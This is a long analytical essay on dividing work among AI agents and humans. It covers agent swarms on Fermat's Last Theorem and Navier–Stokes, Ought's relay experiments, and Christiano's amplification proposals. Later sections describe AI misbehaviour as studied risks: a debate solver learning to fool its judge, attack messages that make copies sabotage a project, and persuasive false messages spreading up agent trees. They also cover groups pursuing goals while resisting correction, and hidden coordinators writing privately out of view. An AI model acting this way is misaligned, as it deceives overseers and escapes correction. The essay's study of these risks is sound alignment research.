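An agent can prove a lemma in isolation, but choosing which lemma to prove depends on the rest of the proof. On the fourth day in August, an agent looked at a lemma that another agent expected to take days. As stated, the lemma relied on a theorem rated as months of work. The agent found a shortcut that worked for the particular curve in the Fermat proof, though not for the general lemma. Only someone who knew the lemma's purpose could see that the special case might be enough. The team likewise proved several of the deepest theorems only in the cases that the argument needed.

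The agents did not meet the message-only condition, because they depended on a record that all of them could read and change. The links in Prove2Me's graph resemble Ought's tree, since a statement goes down and a proved result comes back up. But the agents also shared a plan, reviewed each other's statements and corrected one another.

The agents in August chose how to divide the work and kept dividing it at many levels, which neither OpenAI's puzzle project nor MAKER's main experiment allowed. They didn't have to invent the overall argument, because they followed a published simplification of Wiles's proof. The project therefore didn't test whether agents can find a new proof, and Buzzard said that the formalisation adds nothing to the mathematics. The November team had less freedom, because Anthropic had supplied the top-level milestones.

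A division taken from the literature can also have a piece missing. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which make up all finite groups somewhat as primes make up whole numbers, fills more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of articles. In the early 1980s mathematicians announced that it was complete, but one large case, the quasithin groups, had no finished proof until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published one in 2004. Agents that follow a published division may therefore have to fill gaps in it.

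The last condition, that a human can check the parts, was only partly met. A person can confirm the one-line statement at the top and leave the rest to Lean, but reading all 13 million lines at one line a second would take about 3,600 hours. Buzzard, who helps maintain Mathlib, says that Mathlib doesn't currently accept AI reviews and that its human reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code, so none of the proof can enter the library as it stands. His grant also commits him to producing a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one.

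## Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem

The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem followed a published proof, so they knew roughly which theorems to aim for. In September 2026 OpenAI set agents to work on a famous problem that had no published solution. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid at rest to a singularity in finite time, meaning its speed grows without bound. A computer has checked a Lean version of the proof.

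The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. Whether their solutions always stay smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000.

### Why nobody could hand out the pieces

For a fluid of constant density, the equations say that

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu = f,

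where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f the outside force (the density is set to 1). If any force were allowed, a singularity would be easy to produce. You could pick a flow whose speed becomes infinite, work out the left-hand side, and call the result the force. Normally that force would become infinite too. The prize problem requires a smooth force, so the terms on the left have to become enormous and still cancel almost exactly.

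Mathematicians already had a strategy for this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had learned to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that blows up. The combined force was rough, and the remaining hurdle was to make it smooth. OpenAI's agents could read a saved copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine considers their proof heavily indebted to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. The agents therefore started with a strategy, but without a list of lemmas that would complete the proof.

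The finished proof can be divided into two parts. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, rewrote the first half to make it readable and left the rest to a companion paper. Part I builds a swirling flow that nearly satisfies the equations, and Part II uses rapidly oscillating pulses to cancel the part of the error that matters. Two people could now take one part each, because Part I shows that the error meets an exact technical condition and Part II starts from that condition. But nobody could have put that condition in a brief before someone had thought of using pulses in this way, so working out what the parts should be was a large part of the discovery.

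### How OpenAI organised the agents

On 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, OpenAI began trying a new internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents worked in groups, and each could run code and message other agents in its group.

Different groups received different versions of each problem. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four. Versions A and B ask for a proof that a fluid with no outside force stays smooth, and versions C and D ask for an example of a breakdown, with a smooth force allowed. Giving them to separate groups kept the agents from all pursuing the same answer. However, the versions are alternatives rather than parts of one problem. Each group had a whole problem to solve and only one group had to succeed, whereas a proof needs all of its lemmas.

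Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, taking about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down even without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex, its coding agent, to consolidate the most useful insights from each group, and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that found the proof, with about 10,000 agents running at once, had received this kind of guidance.

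The agents had the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, questioned whether OpenAI had learned of the approach from their work. OpenAI denies using their data to find the proof but can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

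OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens in the work on Navier–Stokes. That averages 270 messages and 13 million tokens, or nearly ten million words, for each of the 10,000 agents. If the totals include smaller groups that also worked on the problem, the true averages are lower. On these figures, an agent sent about three messages an hour and generated about 48,000 tokens for every message it sent.

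No agent could have kept up with all the messages. The group sent more than eight a second. If a message averages 100 tokens, a context window of a million tokens holds 10,000 of them, less than half a per cent of the total. Either the software delivered each message to only a few agents or the agents chose what to read, and OpenAI doesn't say which. This matters because a group of 10,000 that is really many small teams is organised differently from one in which any agent can hear from any other.

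### Ten thousand attempts at one problem

Dividing the work may have had little to do with the result. Each agent was very strong at mathematics and could see the whole problem. Even if an agent working alone had only a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a proof, 10,000 isolated agents would have had a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

OpenAI's later results on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, released in October, make this more plausible. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that almost every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that a result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens on average, which rules out another swarm of 10,000 agents. The average Navier–Stokes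 agent used 13 million tokens, so one agent can settle an open research problem with about as many tokens as one member of the swarm used.

The model usually fails, though. OpenAI had tried it on about 4,000 problems and got a result on roughly one in eleven, and some of those were only special cases. Many parallel attempts are worthwhile in this situation. But the October problems were different, and most were probably easier. One of the most important results, about the Riemann zeta function, didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take this to mean that it needed far more computation.

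A smaller group of agents has also made a discovery. In August an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Claude generated more than 600 ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents. It raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from about 42 per cent to more than 66. This took 31 million tokens, less than a four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total. This is a better example of an orchestrator making a discovery than the Navier–Stokes work, because the model itself started and directed the subagents, but nobody has reported what the same model would have done without them.

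### What the messages could have added

Isolated attempts don't fit OpenAI's account very well either, because the successful group had seen the Euler solution and insights that Codex had consolidated from other groups. Sharing can make a large difference even if every agent works on the whole problem. Suppose a proof needs three ideas, one after another, and an agent has a one-in-100 chance of finding each. An agent working alone finds all three one time in a million, so the chance that any of 10,000 isolated agents does is about 1 per cent. If the agents pass on each idea as soon as one of them finds it, success is almost certain. No agent has received a subtask. The gain comes entirely from letting each agent start where the best of the others left off.

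This only works if agents can recognise a good idea. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested it with identical agents that had the same goal, a shared directory and no orchestrator. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 8.0 per cent of games, against 2.2 per cent for the best of five independent agents. Matching the team took 33 independent agents and nearly five times as many tokens. In one game, all 64 agents that worked alone failed, while teams of five succeeded in 65 per cent of their attempts. Most of the gain came from a few of the 25 games.

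A player in these games knows when it has cleared a level, so the others can tell whose approach is working. On a set of command-line jobs, where such feedback was poor, two agents that communicated did no better than two that didn't. On the games, independent agents were also ahead until each had used about 400,000 tokens. The Navier–Stokes agents had far larger budgets, but it's less clear how good their feedback was. They could check a finished lemma, but no score shows how close an unfinished argument is to a proof. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents used Lean during the search, and the formalisation it describes came afterwards.

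The controlled studies also used small teams. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), which gave each agent 12 hours, a team's advantage over the same number of independent agents increased with team size up to about ten agents. On a fixed budget, once teams reached the best size, adding more teams worked better than adding members. This is more consistent with using several groups, as OpenAI did, than with using a single group of 10,000, though the best size sometimes grew with the budget.

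*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that communication helped teams of four on only some tasks, and that their progress flattened until the agents dropped their long session histories. OpenAI's consolidated prompts may have had a similar effect, if fresh agents received them. They could also have helped by telling 10,000 agents which approaches were worth pursuing.

OpenAI's account best fits a parallel search in which strong agents each worked on the whole problem and shared what they found. This is evidence that a group can make discoveries by pooling its progress. It is much weaker evidence that this group made its discovery by dividing the problem into parts, because OpenAI describes no such division. Still, among 2.7 million messages, it would be surprising if no agent had asked another to prove a particular lemma.

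### Which conditions held

The run clearly failed two of the five conditions for a full test of factored cognition. Its budgets weren't small, and OpenAI gave each group a complete problem rather than a self-contained piece of a larger one. Agents may have written smaller, self-contained tasks for each other, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

The message condition was partly met. Agents within a group influenced each other by message, but insights also reached them through prompts that Codex had helped to prepare. OpenAI's account doesn't mention shared files, though there may have been some.

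OpenAI's staff made several of the decisions that an orchestrator would make in a full test. They assigned the versions, chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after the Euler result, and decided when to combine the groups' insights. The agents had freedom within their groups, but it is unknown whether they divided the work further, and at how many levels. Lean verifies the proof, and Lei and Ren's version shows that mathematicians can put the argument into readable form, but neither helps a human check the steps by which the agents found it.

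### The comparison that nobody has published

OpenAI has published neither the agents' messages nor a single agent's attempt at the problem. It also switched the agents to a further-trained model during the run, so the proof may have arrived when it did because the model improved rather than because of how the agents worked together.

Woit (2026), in *A Modest Proposal*, argued that mathematicians should ask AI companies for the kind of detail experimental scientists already publish, including which agents and training data they used, what prompts they gave, and when. A reader objected that a proof anyone can check by computer is already more reproducible than most mathematics. That is fair for the theorem, but a correct proof would look the same whether 10,000 agents had cooperated or one of them had got lucky, so it can't show how much the cooperation contributed. A group of mathematicians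 that formed to advise OpenAI has also called for companies to release details of how they get their results.

A record of the agents' messages would show whether they mostly asked each other for pieces of work, reported findings, or repeated each other. The proper control, running another 10,000 agents without messages, would cost about as much as the original run. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put that run's computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

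Starting with the Euler run would be cheaper. It took at most 5,000 agent-hours, against up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes, so repeating it would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. OpenAI could give the Euler problem to 100 agents that can't communicate and to another 100 that can, using the same model for both and a copy of the internet from before the solution came out. One pair of runs would be weak evidence, since either group could succeed by luck, but ten pairs would still cost less than the Navier–Stokes run did.

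## What the human experiments predicted, and what agents did

Ought's volunteers and the agents of 2026 did work too different to compare with a single score, but each way the volunteers failed still implies a prediction about agents. Agents should repeat the failures that came from dividing the work, but may avoid those that came from slow reading, small groups or inexperience.

Ought didn't offer its results as predictions. In the discussion under *solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber explained that if groups had found the relay easy, Ought might have held competitions between teams to develop better strategies. But before anyone had played, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah guessed that one of the harder puzzles would take a chain of players more than 50 times as long as one person, or over 250 hours. A 45-minute puzzle seemed more feasible to Shah, though perhaps only because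 the fifth player would ignore the first four players' notes and solve it alone.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, later heard much the same story from a participant. The participant said that the shared document was mostly useless and that people kept repeating work until one player, usually the same one, ignored the document and solved the whole problem in a single turn. This account is second-hand, and it doesn't fit every chain, since the players on Prize Strings built on each other's code. But if it is roughly right, some of the relay's four successes came from reaching the right person rather than from dividing the work.

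| Prediction | Verdict | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Getting oriented uses up a worker's budget | Overcome on small projects, borne out on large ones | Reading speed, context size, searchable records |
| Small errors survive because nobody sees enough to find them | Overcome where a program checks each piece | Automatic checks |
| Missing evidence goes unnoticed | Overcome in formal mathematics, largely untested elsewhere | Automatic checks |
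| Judgments vary too much to trust singly | Partly overcome | Votes are cheap, but copies share mistakes |
| Writing good subtasks is the scarce skill | Borne out | One good set of instructions serves every copy |

### Reading time and lost bugs

Some relay players could not cope with ten-page documents. A model can read a document of that length in seconds, and it would fill less than one per cent of a million-token context window, so the problem no longer exists at the relay's scale.

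The problem came back when the projects grew, as in the failed early attempts on Fermat's Last Theorem, where agents lost track of the work. A better memory wouldn't have been enough, because the plan kept changing. Anthropic's technical report on the successful run plots the number of proved theorems that the final theorem depended on, and the line dips on the seventh day. It dips because the agents had changed which theorems depended on which, not because any work was lost. An agent relying on what it had read the day before would have had an outdated plan, so the agents needed a record they could query each time they looked for work.

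Anthropic also found a way to do some of the work of getting oriented once instead of every time. In a passage that Willison quotes, one agent tried a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrote its description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40 per cent less time. A reader of Ought's relay had proposed something similar, a player whose only job was to organise the notes.

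The relay's most famous bug, a single wrong line, survived 41 players. Project Euler could confirm or reject only the final number, so a player who got it wrong learned nothing about where the mistake was. Agents now routinely catch this sort of error in formal proofs because Lean checks every lemma and shows where a failure is. This doesn't depend on each agent seeing more, since most agents that rely on a long proof never open it. MAKER got a similar effect to Lean's checks for Towers of Hanoi by voting on each move.

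The old prediction still holds when each piece goes unchecked. OpenAI's book summariser, for example, passed its mistakes up from one level of the tree to the next.

### What nobody thought to look for

Ought's judges rarely noticed that part of a claim had no evidence behind it. In Lean this problem disappears, because a proof with a missing step doesn't compile. Knowing how many answers a question has, as with the one about company boards, gives weaker protection. Most research questions have no known number of answers, and Anthropic hasn't published how often its research reports leave out something important.

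The judges might have done better with easier steps. Ought attributed eight of the nine false claims the judges accepted partly to overly complicated steps, which required them to weigh fine points of wording as well as spot gaps. A strong model would probably handle the wording better, but it still couldn't use clues from a part of the review it hadn't seen.

This would be cheap to test because Ought published all its argument trees. Giving each of the 207 steps to a current model eight times would take about 1,700 short calls and cost perhaps tens of dollars. The models may have read Ebert's reviews in training, so new arguments about newer reviews would be a better test, but writing those arguments would cost more than the calls.

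The spread in the judges' estimates was also informative. Using the 25th-percentile estimate for each step, Ought found that nine of the 25 false claims had at least one step rated below 25 per cent, compared with one of the 24 true claims. Rejecting only those ten would have kept 23 true claims and 16 false ones. Strong doubt was therefore a good sign that a claim was false, but most false claims didn't prompt it.

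Collecting more opinions from agents costs almost nothing, and it helps when their mistakes are independent. The test on Colombian law showed that they often aren't. Ought's human judges disagreed too much for any one of them to be reliable, whereas models may agree on a wrong answer, and extra votes then make that answer look more certain.

### Briefs between identical copies

Of the five predictions, the one about subtasks has held up best. Anthropic's early subagents duplicated each other's searches because the orchestrator's briefs left out what it intended. Shared training should have made briefs easier to write, because the orchestrator and its subagents use words the same way and learned the same facts. But it doesn't give subagents what the orchestrator works out during the task.

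Lecture slides from UT Austin compare two briefs on the same subject. In the vague one, the subagent has to research subagents, say what matters and be thorough. In the better one, it has to find measured costs of agent teams, using only official Anthropic sources, and stop after three sources. It can return at most five claims, each with a link and the exact supporting passage. The slides sum up the lesson as "Specificity divides labor; verbosity does not". Adding "be thorough" makes a brief longer without making clear what the subagent should leave to others, and assigning a role such as "researcher" doesn't make that clear either.

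Longer explanations can even do harm. Goldhaber and Evans cite a study in which people took turns improving their use of a tool, with limits on what each could pass to the next. People who received a theory of why something worked sometimes did worse, and the researchers speculated that the theory made them stop experimenting too soon. This is consistent with tests of the AORCHESTRA system, in which subagents given everything the orchestrator had seen did no better than those given only an instruction.

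### Wentworth's infinite bureaucracy

Wentworth, who called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy", thought in 2022 that the human experiments had merely confirmed what any office worker already knew. He made the case in an open rant, warning readers that it gave one-sided intuitions and not a considered judgement. His central claim was that dividing problems well is difficult, and that people who have worked at a company with more than a dozen employees have watched others fail at it every day.

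The argument depends on what Wentworth calls interfaces, the boundaries that let two people work separately without needing to know much about each other's work. Good interfaces are hard to find and worth a lot of money, so if people could find them reliably, somebody would already be getting rich from it. Wentworth's example is a contract. A business owner who knows what the deal is for and a lawyer who knows contract law will usually produce a worse contract together than an owner who also knows the law, because so much of what matters depends on both kinds of knowledge. Companies haven't solved this problem, despite having had centuries and plenty of incentive to do so.

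Wentworth agreed with a reader that groups achieve things individuals can't, but pointed out that 100 people working for a month spend 100 times as many hours as one person. The relevant question is whether a group can succeed when no member does a very large chunk of the work. Listing problems that divide well, such as assembly lines, doesn't help either, because a safety plan built on dividing problems fails if even one essential part of alignment can't be divided. Wentworth was "a lot more optimistic" about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world.

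The agent results fit this critique quite well. The most impressive ones, in mathematics, don't meet Wentworth's standard because each agent did so much work. The average agent on the Navier–Stokes problem generated about 13 million tokens. MAKER's workers did work in tiny chunks, but people supplied the strategy. Wentworth makes the same complaint about two earlier papers, probably OpenAI's puzzle and book projects, which got "ok results" on tasks that were easy to divide. On simulated customer service, which is much closer to the real world, an orchestrated team did far worse than one agent.

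The critique also helps explain why successes cluster where a machine can check the parts. Wentworth argued that someone without background knowledge can't tell a good answer from a convincing bad one, and that delegating doesn't help because they would have the same trouble choosing whom to trust. Lean removes that obstacle by checking proofs mechanically, so an orchestrator can accept a proved lemma about algebraic geometry without understanding the subject.

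Two things have gone better than Wentworth's account suggests. In the August Fermat run, agents found workable divisions thousands of times, many levels deep, and about 97 per cent of the theorems they had proved on the platform ended up in the final proof. They had a published argument to follow, but they had to divide it into Lean lemmas themselves. The contract problem has also shrunk. A language model has knowledge of contract law, programming and a fair amount about running a business, so one instance can do both jobs. It still lacks information about what the user wants, which no amount of training on public text can supply.

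### Whether copies of one person escape office politics

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on alignment, thought that human organisations were a poor guide to HCH. Nearly all economic theories of why firms and markets waste effort assume that the participants want different things. Without that assumption, most of the waste disappears from the models. Everyone in HCH is an imitation of the same person, so the waste may disappear there too.

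Wentworth had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared the same goals but still had plenty of coordination problems. On this view, coordination is hard mainly because people lack information. Another participant described a group house that, early in the pandemic, spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. The housemates agreed on what they wanted and trusted each other to be honest, but each rule had drawbacks that only some of them could see. When they switched to charging each person a dollar per "microcovid", a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease, most of the negotiating stopped.

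Shah accepted that information is costly but listed three differences between a human office and a tree of AI agents:

- The agents could simply try to do the task, without careers to protect.
- Designers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas each new employee needs training.
- The tree could be vastly larger. If an agent can ask two subquestions and the training loop runs 100 times, the result approximates a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰.

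Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, and added that if so much depended on them, testing them on people should be a high priority. The agent evidence supports Shah here, because agents' procedures can be changed faster than any company could change the habits of thousands of employees. When Anthropic added four requirements for a good brief to its lead agent's prompt, every later lead agent had them. Prove2Me's rule that nobody can edit a posted statement also applied to every agent from the start.

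The evidence so far favors Wentworth on whether shared goals are enough for coordination. Identical agents with the same objective still duplicated work and misread each other. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that language-model agents were "not yet great" at coordinating and delegating in real time, and it didn't attribute this to conflicting interests.

The argument from size is untested. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies tend to get worse as they grow, and controlled studies of agent teams have found that the benefit of adding members levels off early. But no one has run anything like 100 rounds of amplification and distillation, so nobody knows whether a tree of 10³⁰ workers would behave like a very large bureaucracy.

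Wentworth also worried that in a large enough tree, the messages that reach the top will be the ones best at getting passed on, even if nobody intends this. A worker far down the tree might ignore its question and send back a message saying that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, each worker passes it up, whether or not it is true. A milder version of this problem appeared in Anthropic's early research system, where subagents distracted each other with too many updates. The lead agents could fix that with better prompts, but no experiment has looked for the more dangerous version in a deep tree.

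### Leaving the meeting early

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, objects to factored cognition because of how he thinks understanding works. He thinks of the brain as a great many small parts that are mostly idle, each becoming active when a situation relevant to it comes up. For example, a programmer can use the rough rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because another part of the programmer's mind becomes active whenever a file path comes up and brings the exception to mind.

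In a good meeting, you might say nothing for half an hour, until someone suggests an idea you tried last week and you tell them it failed. In factored cognition, Byrnes says, you present your report and leave the room, so you aren't there when your knowledge becomes relevant. In engineering teams, Byrnes had seen that the best way to solve a problem with a laser was sometimes to change an algorithm. Ten people can design a better product than one, but only by constantly explaining things to each other until their understanding overlaps. Byrnes expects the project would collapse if you replaced them with 100 people who each had a tenth of the time.

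Part of this objection no longer holds. Every subagent starts with the file-path rule and millions of others like it, because they come from training rather than the project. In Byrnes's terms, most of the parts of the mind are present in every worker. A worker can still lack what another learned during the project, and on this point the agent evidence mostly favours Byrnes. In the Fermat run, one agent finished a step far sooner than expected because it remembered one of its own earlier proofs, and the AgentRadio teams did much better once their members could follow each other's progress.

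A searchable record only partly substitutes for staying with a project over time. An agent on Prove2Me can find an old lemma if it thinks to look for one, but Byrnes's programmer didn't have to look, because seeing the file path was enough of a warning.

### What a few dozen volunteers could prove

Shah defends Ought by arguing that it deliberately chose tasks where success would be very informative. If people who had never read a textbook could solve its hardest exercise by dividing it up, that would go a long way towards a safety case for amplification. Failure would mean little, because nobody expected a small group to manage it without further tricks. Evans said the experiments aimed to learn whether amplification, debate and related approaches were viable, which a failure on a very hard task can't settle.

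In July 2018, Ought (2018) still planned to postpone extensive experiments until it had a web app with "cache-based automation", which would reuse recorded answers when a question recurred and so let a few people stand in for many. It had run only informal trials with one user at a time, and admitted that it should already have tried several at once. One person could act as manager and hand out the tasks, which would show with little effort how much harder it is to divide a problem among isolated people than to have one person do the whole breakdown. Seven years later, Kim and colleagues ran a version of that comparison with agents.

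Ought's figures support the defence. In 2019 it had more than 60 participants, who together worked over 150 hours a week. The two-level tree in Ought's own thought experiment needs about 2,525 hours, so a single question would have taken them about 17 weeks. Ought never came close to the size at which Shah expects trees to become interesting.

The problem with this defence is that if neither failures on hard tasks nor successes on easy tasks count, human experiments could hardly have produced evidence against factored cognition. Wentworth preferred to look at ordinary companies, which offer far more evidence without the need to run experiments. The agent results suggest that the volunteers' failures were weak evidence of how much a large tree could achieve, but a good guide to where it would struggle. Teams with a million times the budget still had to solve the problems of getting oriented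 and writing briefs.

Ought's test is no longer too expensive to run. If each of 10,101 agents could use about 5,300 tokens, roughly what a person reads in fifteen minutes, the two-level tree would use 54 million. That would cost about $2,200 per question at Claude Fable 5.2's list price, even if every token were output. But the test also requires workers who haven't read the textbook, and a leading model has almost certainly read it. The small token budget would limit how long the model could think about the exercise, but not how much physics it already knew.

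## Strong copies of one model, and trees of weak overseers

In most orchestrator systems the workers are about as capable as the lead. An agent that proved one lemma in the Fermat project could just as well have planned the project. The workers in Christiano's proposals start out weaker. They are people with little time, who may know little about the subject but whose intentions others have reason to trust. They work in a tree so that they can jointly supervise a model that none of them could judge alone, whereas orchestrator systems use a tree to save time, cover more ground and keep clutter out of the context window.

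Present orchestrator–subagent systems have nearly all the features of the designs in an appendix to *Capability amplification*, which Christiano first posted in 2016. There, a "leader" agent can start subagents, question them and copy itself. In later variants, the subagents can start their own subagents, and the original question sits in an external memory so that agents can run programs on it without reading it all.

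The workers in amplification don't stay weak, though. After enough rounds they are very capable, and Christiano and colleagues thought the human might eventually let them choose the subquestions too. The argument for trusting them is inductive. Each one learned from a group that people already trusted, going back to one person at the start. Starting with a weak worker makes the base case easy to believe.

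### The argument that alignment survives

Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* gives the argument roughly as follows:

1. The first model learns to imitate a well-meaning person closely, so it behaves as that person would.
2. The person works with many copies of the model. Each copy still behaves as the person would, so the group is well-meaning too.
3. A new model learns to reproduce the group's decisions, through training narrow enough to add no behaviour of its own.
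4. The new model replaces the old one, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

Cotra says only that "we can hope" steps 2 and 3 preserve alignment. Christiano wrote separately about three ways step 2 could fail.

One problem is that rare mistakes add up. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of a model that misbehaves 1 per cent of the time. If a result depends on ten of its decisions and any bad decision spoils it, the result is bad 9.6 per cent of the time. Christiano's remedy is to have three copies propose an action and vote. If copies fail independently, at least two of the three fail only about 0.03 per cent of the time, which cuts the risk over ten decisions to 0.3 per cent. That is the best case, because it assumes that two good copies can recognise each other's good proposals and that the bad copy isn't much cleverer than they are.

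Voting among copies doesn't protect against what Christiano calls an attack, a message that makes any copy stop cooperating. An argument that persuades one copy of Christiano to sabotage the project will also persuade the others. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* proposes dividing questions until every piece is too simple to contain an attack. The complexity of a question Q is −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability that a random procedure produces Q. Half of the time, this procedure picks a question and then takes one of its subquestions.

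Suppose every question has 16 subquestions. The procedure then produces a given subquestion with at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the questions that lead to it. So the subquestion is simpler than its parent if the parent accounts for less than 1/32 of that total. This means someone who sees only the subquestion should have less than a one-in-32 chance of guessing the parent. "When did this happen?" meets this condition because it could come from a question about the Great Depression, the Spanish flu or many other events.

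Christiano expected to find a better measure of complexity, but this approach does let people test the remaining risk. Ten people could write about two million test questions a year, and they might find attacks ten to a thousand times faster by searching for them than by chance. Christiano felt safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack, but unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰.

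A group loses some ability when questions are divided this finely. If no translator ever sees a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough division the group may be able to do little more than recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepted this loss but didn't know whether enough of these limited workers could still solve arbitrarily hard problems.

Finally, a group can misbehave even when none of its members does. One cause is the spread of messages that are good at getting passed on, which also worried Wentworth. Another is a series of steps that are each innocent on their own. One worker asks what the user wants, another asks which behaviour would best achieve it, and the group ends up single-mindedly pursuing a goal instead of helping the user and accepting correction. Christiano thought good sense wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the people in the tree would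 need a theory of which kinds of optimisation are dangerous, and none existed.

Critics doubted the argument more broadly. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong objected to treating alignment as something a system has and can pass on. A spam filter is aligned while it can't influence who sends what, but might not be if it could. On this view, a model's good behaviour on easier tasks doesn't establish that its successor will be aligned on the new tasks people give it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, complained in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that solutions to one difficulty seemed to make others worse, and that no single set-up solved them all. The translation example supports Yudkowsky, since dividing the work protects the workers but also takes away some of their skill.

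### Workers trained on results

Current models first learn to imitate human text, but developers then train them with reinforcement learning, much of it on outcomes such as whether a program passes its tests. This breaks step 1 because the finished model doesn't closely imitate any person. It also breaks step 3 because rewarding results reinforces any behaviour that achieves them, including behaviour that nobody demonstrated. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, for example, the solver learned to fool its judge. Cotra counts reinforcement learning as a narrow technique only when people reward each choice for how reasonable it looks, not for its eventual consequences.

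Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes two variants of HCH. One predicts what the human would say, and the other uses reinforcement learning to maximise the human's rating of its answer, with the system helping the human judge. Christiano guessed that the maximising variant could be as capable as its learning algorithm allowed and that the predicting one probably couldn't. It was unclear whether either would keep reflecting the human's judgement. Training on outcomes departs further from HCH, because no person judges the answer.

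Step 2 partly holds up. Copies of one model are equally able, as the voting scheme requires, although they may share mistakes. The defence against attacks holds up less well, because it needs subquestions that reveal almost nothing about the larger task. Anthropic's subagents and OpenAI's book summariser both did better when workers knew more about the purpose of their work, so developers who want good results will write the briefs that the security argument rules out. This seems to me the most serious conflict between the agent results and the alignment proposals.

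Orchestrators may still be trustworthy, but trust in them has to come from somewhere else, such as tests of the model or a proof checker that makes the workers' motives irrelevant.

### A coordinator nobody can see

There is little experimental evidence on whether models that behave well alone also behave well in groups. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) reports 365 simulations, each with five agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had an open leader and some had no leader. In the rest, a hidden coordinator edited the discussion, and the other agents received its edits as policy updates from the system. Half of the experimental conditions added long ethical instructions.

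In 180 runs, a fictional building-management system made increasingly abusive demands, ending with an order to choose one member to send out into freezing weather. Agents could speak publicly, whisper to each other or write privately. In the groups with ethical instructions, private writing made up 44 per cent of hidden coordinators' actions, 11 per cent of their workers' actions, 22 per cent of open leaders' actions and 6 per cent of actions by agents without a leader. Fukui combined the share of private writing with counts of certain keywords into a "dissociation" score, which was about one standard deviation higher with a hidden coordinator than with an open leader.

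Much of this has a simpler explanation. The hidden coordinator's instructions told it that the other members couldn't directly see its statements, so it had little reason to speak publicly. The score covers all five agents, so the coordinator's private writing raised it. This doesn't explain why the workers also wrote privately more often than agents in leaderless groups, but that difference is much smaller.

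In the other 185 runs, the groups reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 of the runs. Every group given planted errors found at least one, whatever its structure. Fukui concludes that tests of output can miss changes in how agents behave privately. But because every group succeeded, the test could not show a difference between them. The scoring also relied on matching keywords, which appeared in all 60 reviews of specifications without planted errors.

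The study has other limits, most of which Fukui acknowledges. It used one model, and Fukui registered the hypotheses after the runs with abusive demands were complete but before analysing them. The registered plan did not include the comparison between coordinators and their workers. For factored cognition, the main limit is that every condition used a group of five agents, so the study can't show whether five agents behave worse than one. It also didn't test whether a group would carry out a harmful plan in harmless-looking steps.

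### What a team of experts can't show

*Capability amplification* includes a task that shows how much weaker Christiano's workers could be. They have to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each has only one day and has never encountered calculus. Nobody can learn relativity from scratch in a day, so the understanding has to be spread across many people who can still write correct sentences together.

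A reader of *Humans Consulting HCH* asked what ten levels of workers could do if each had one day and could ask ten subquestions. Such a tree would have about 1.1 billion workers doing a total of three million years of work. Christiano thought that going from no calculus to general relativity was "in the ballpark" if messages could include pointers to other material. The reader doubted this because one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

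A strong model could write such a textbook without any help, so if a team of its copies succeeded, that wouldn't show that weak workers are enough. Every copy would have the knowledge that Christiano's workers lack. Success would still support the capability claim, because it would show that the model could divide the task into parts that fit together. It wouldn't show that the textbook was trustworthy unless somebody could check it.

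### Models that call themselves

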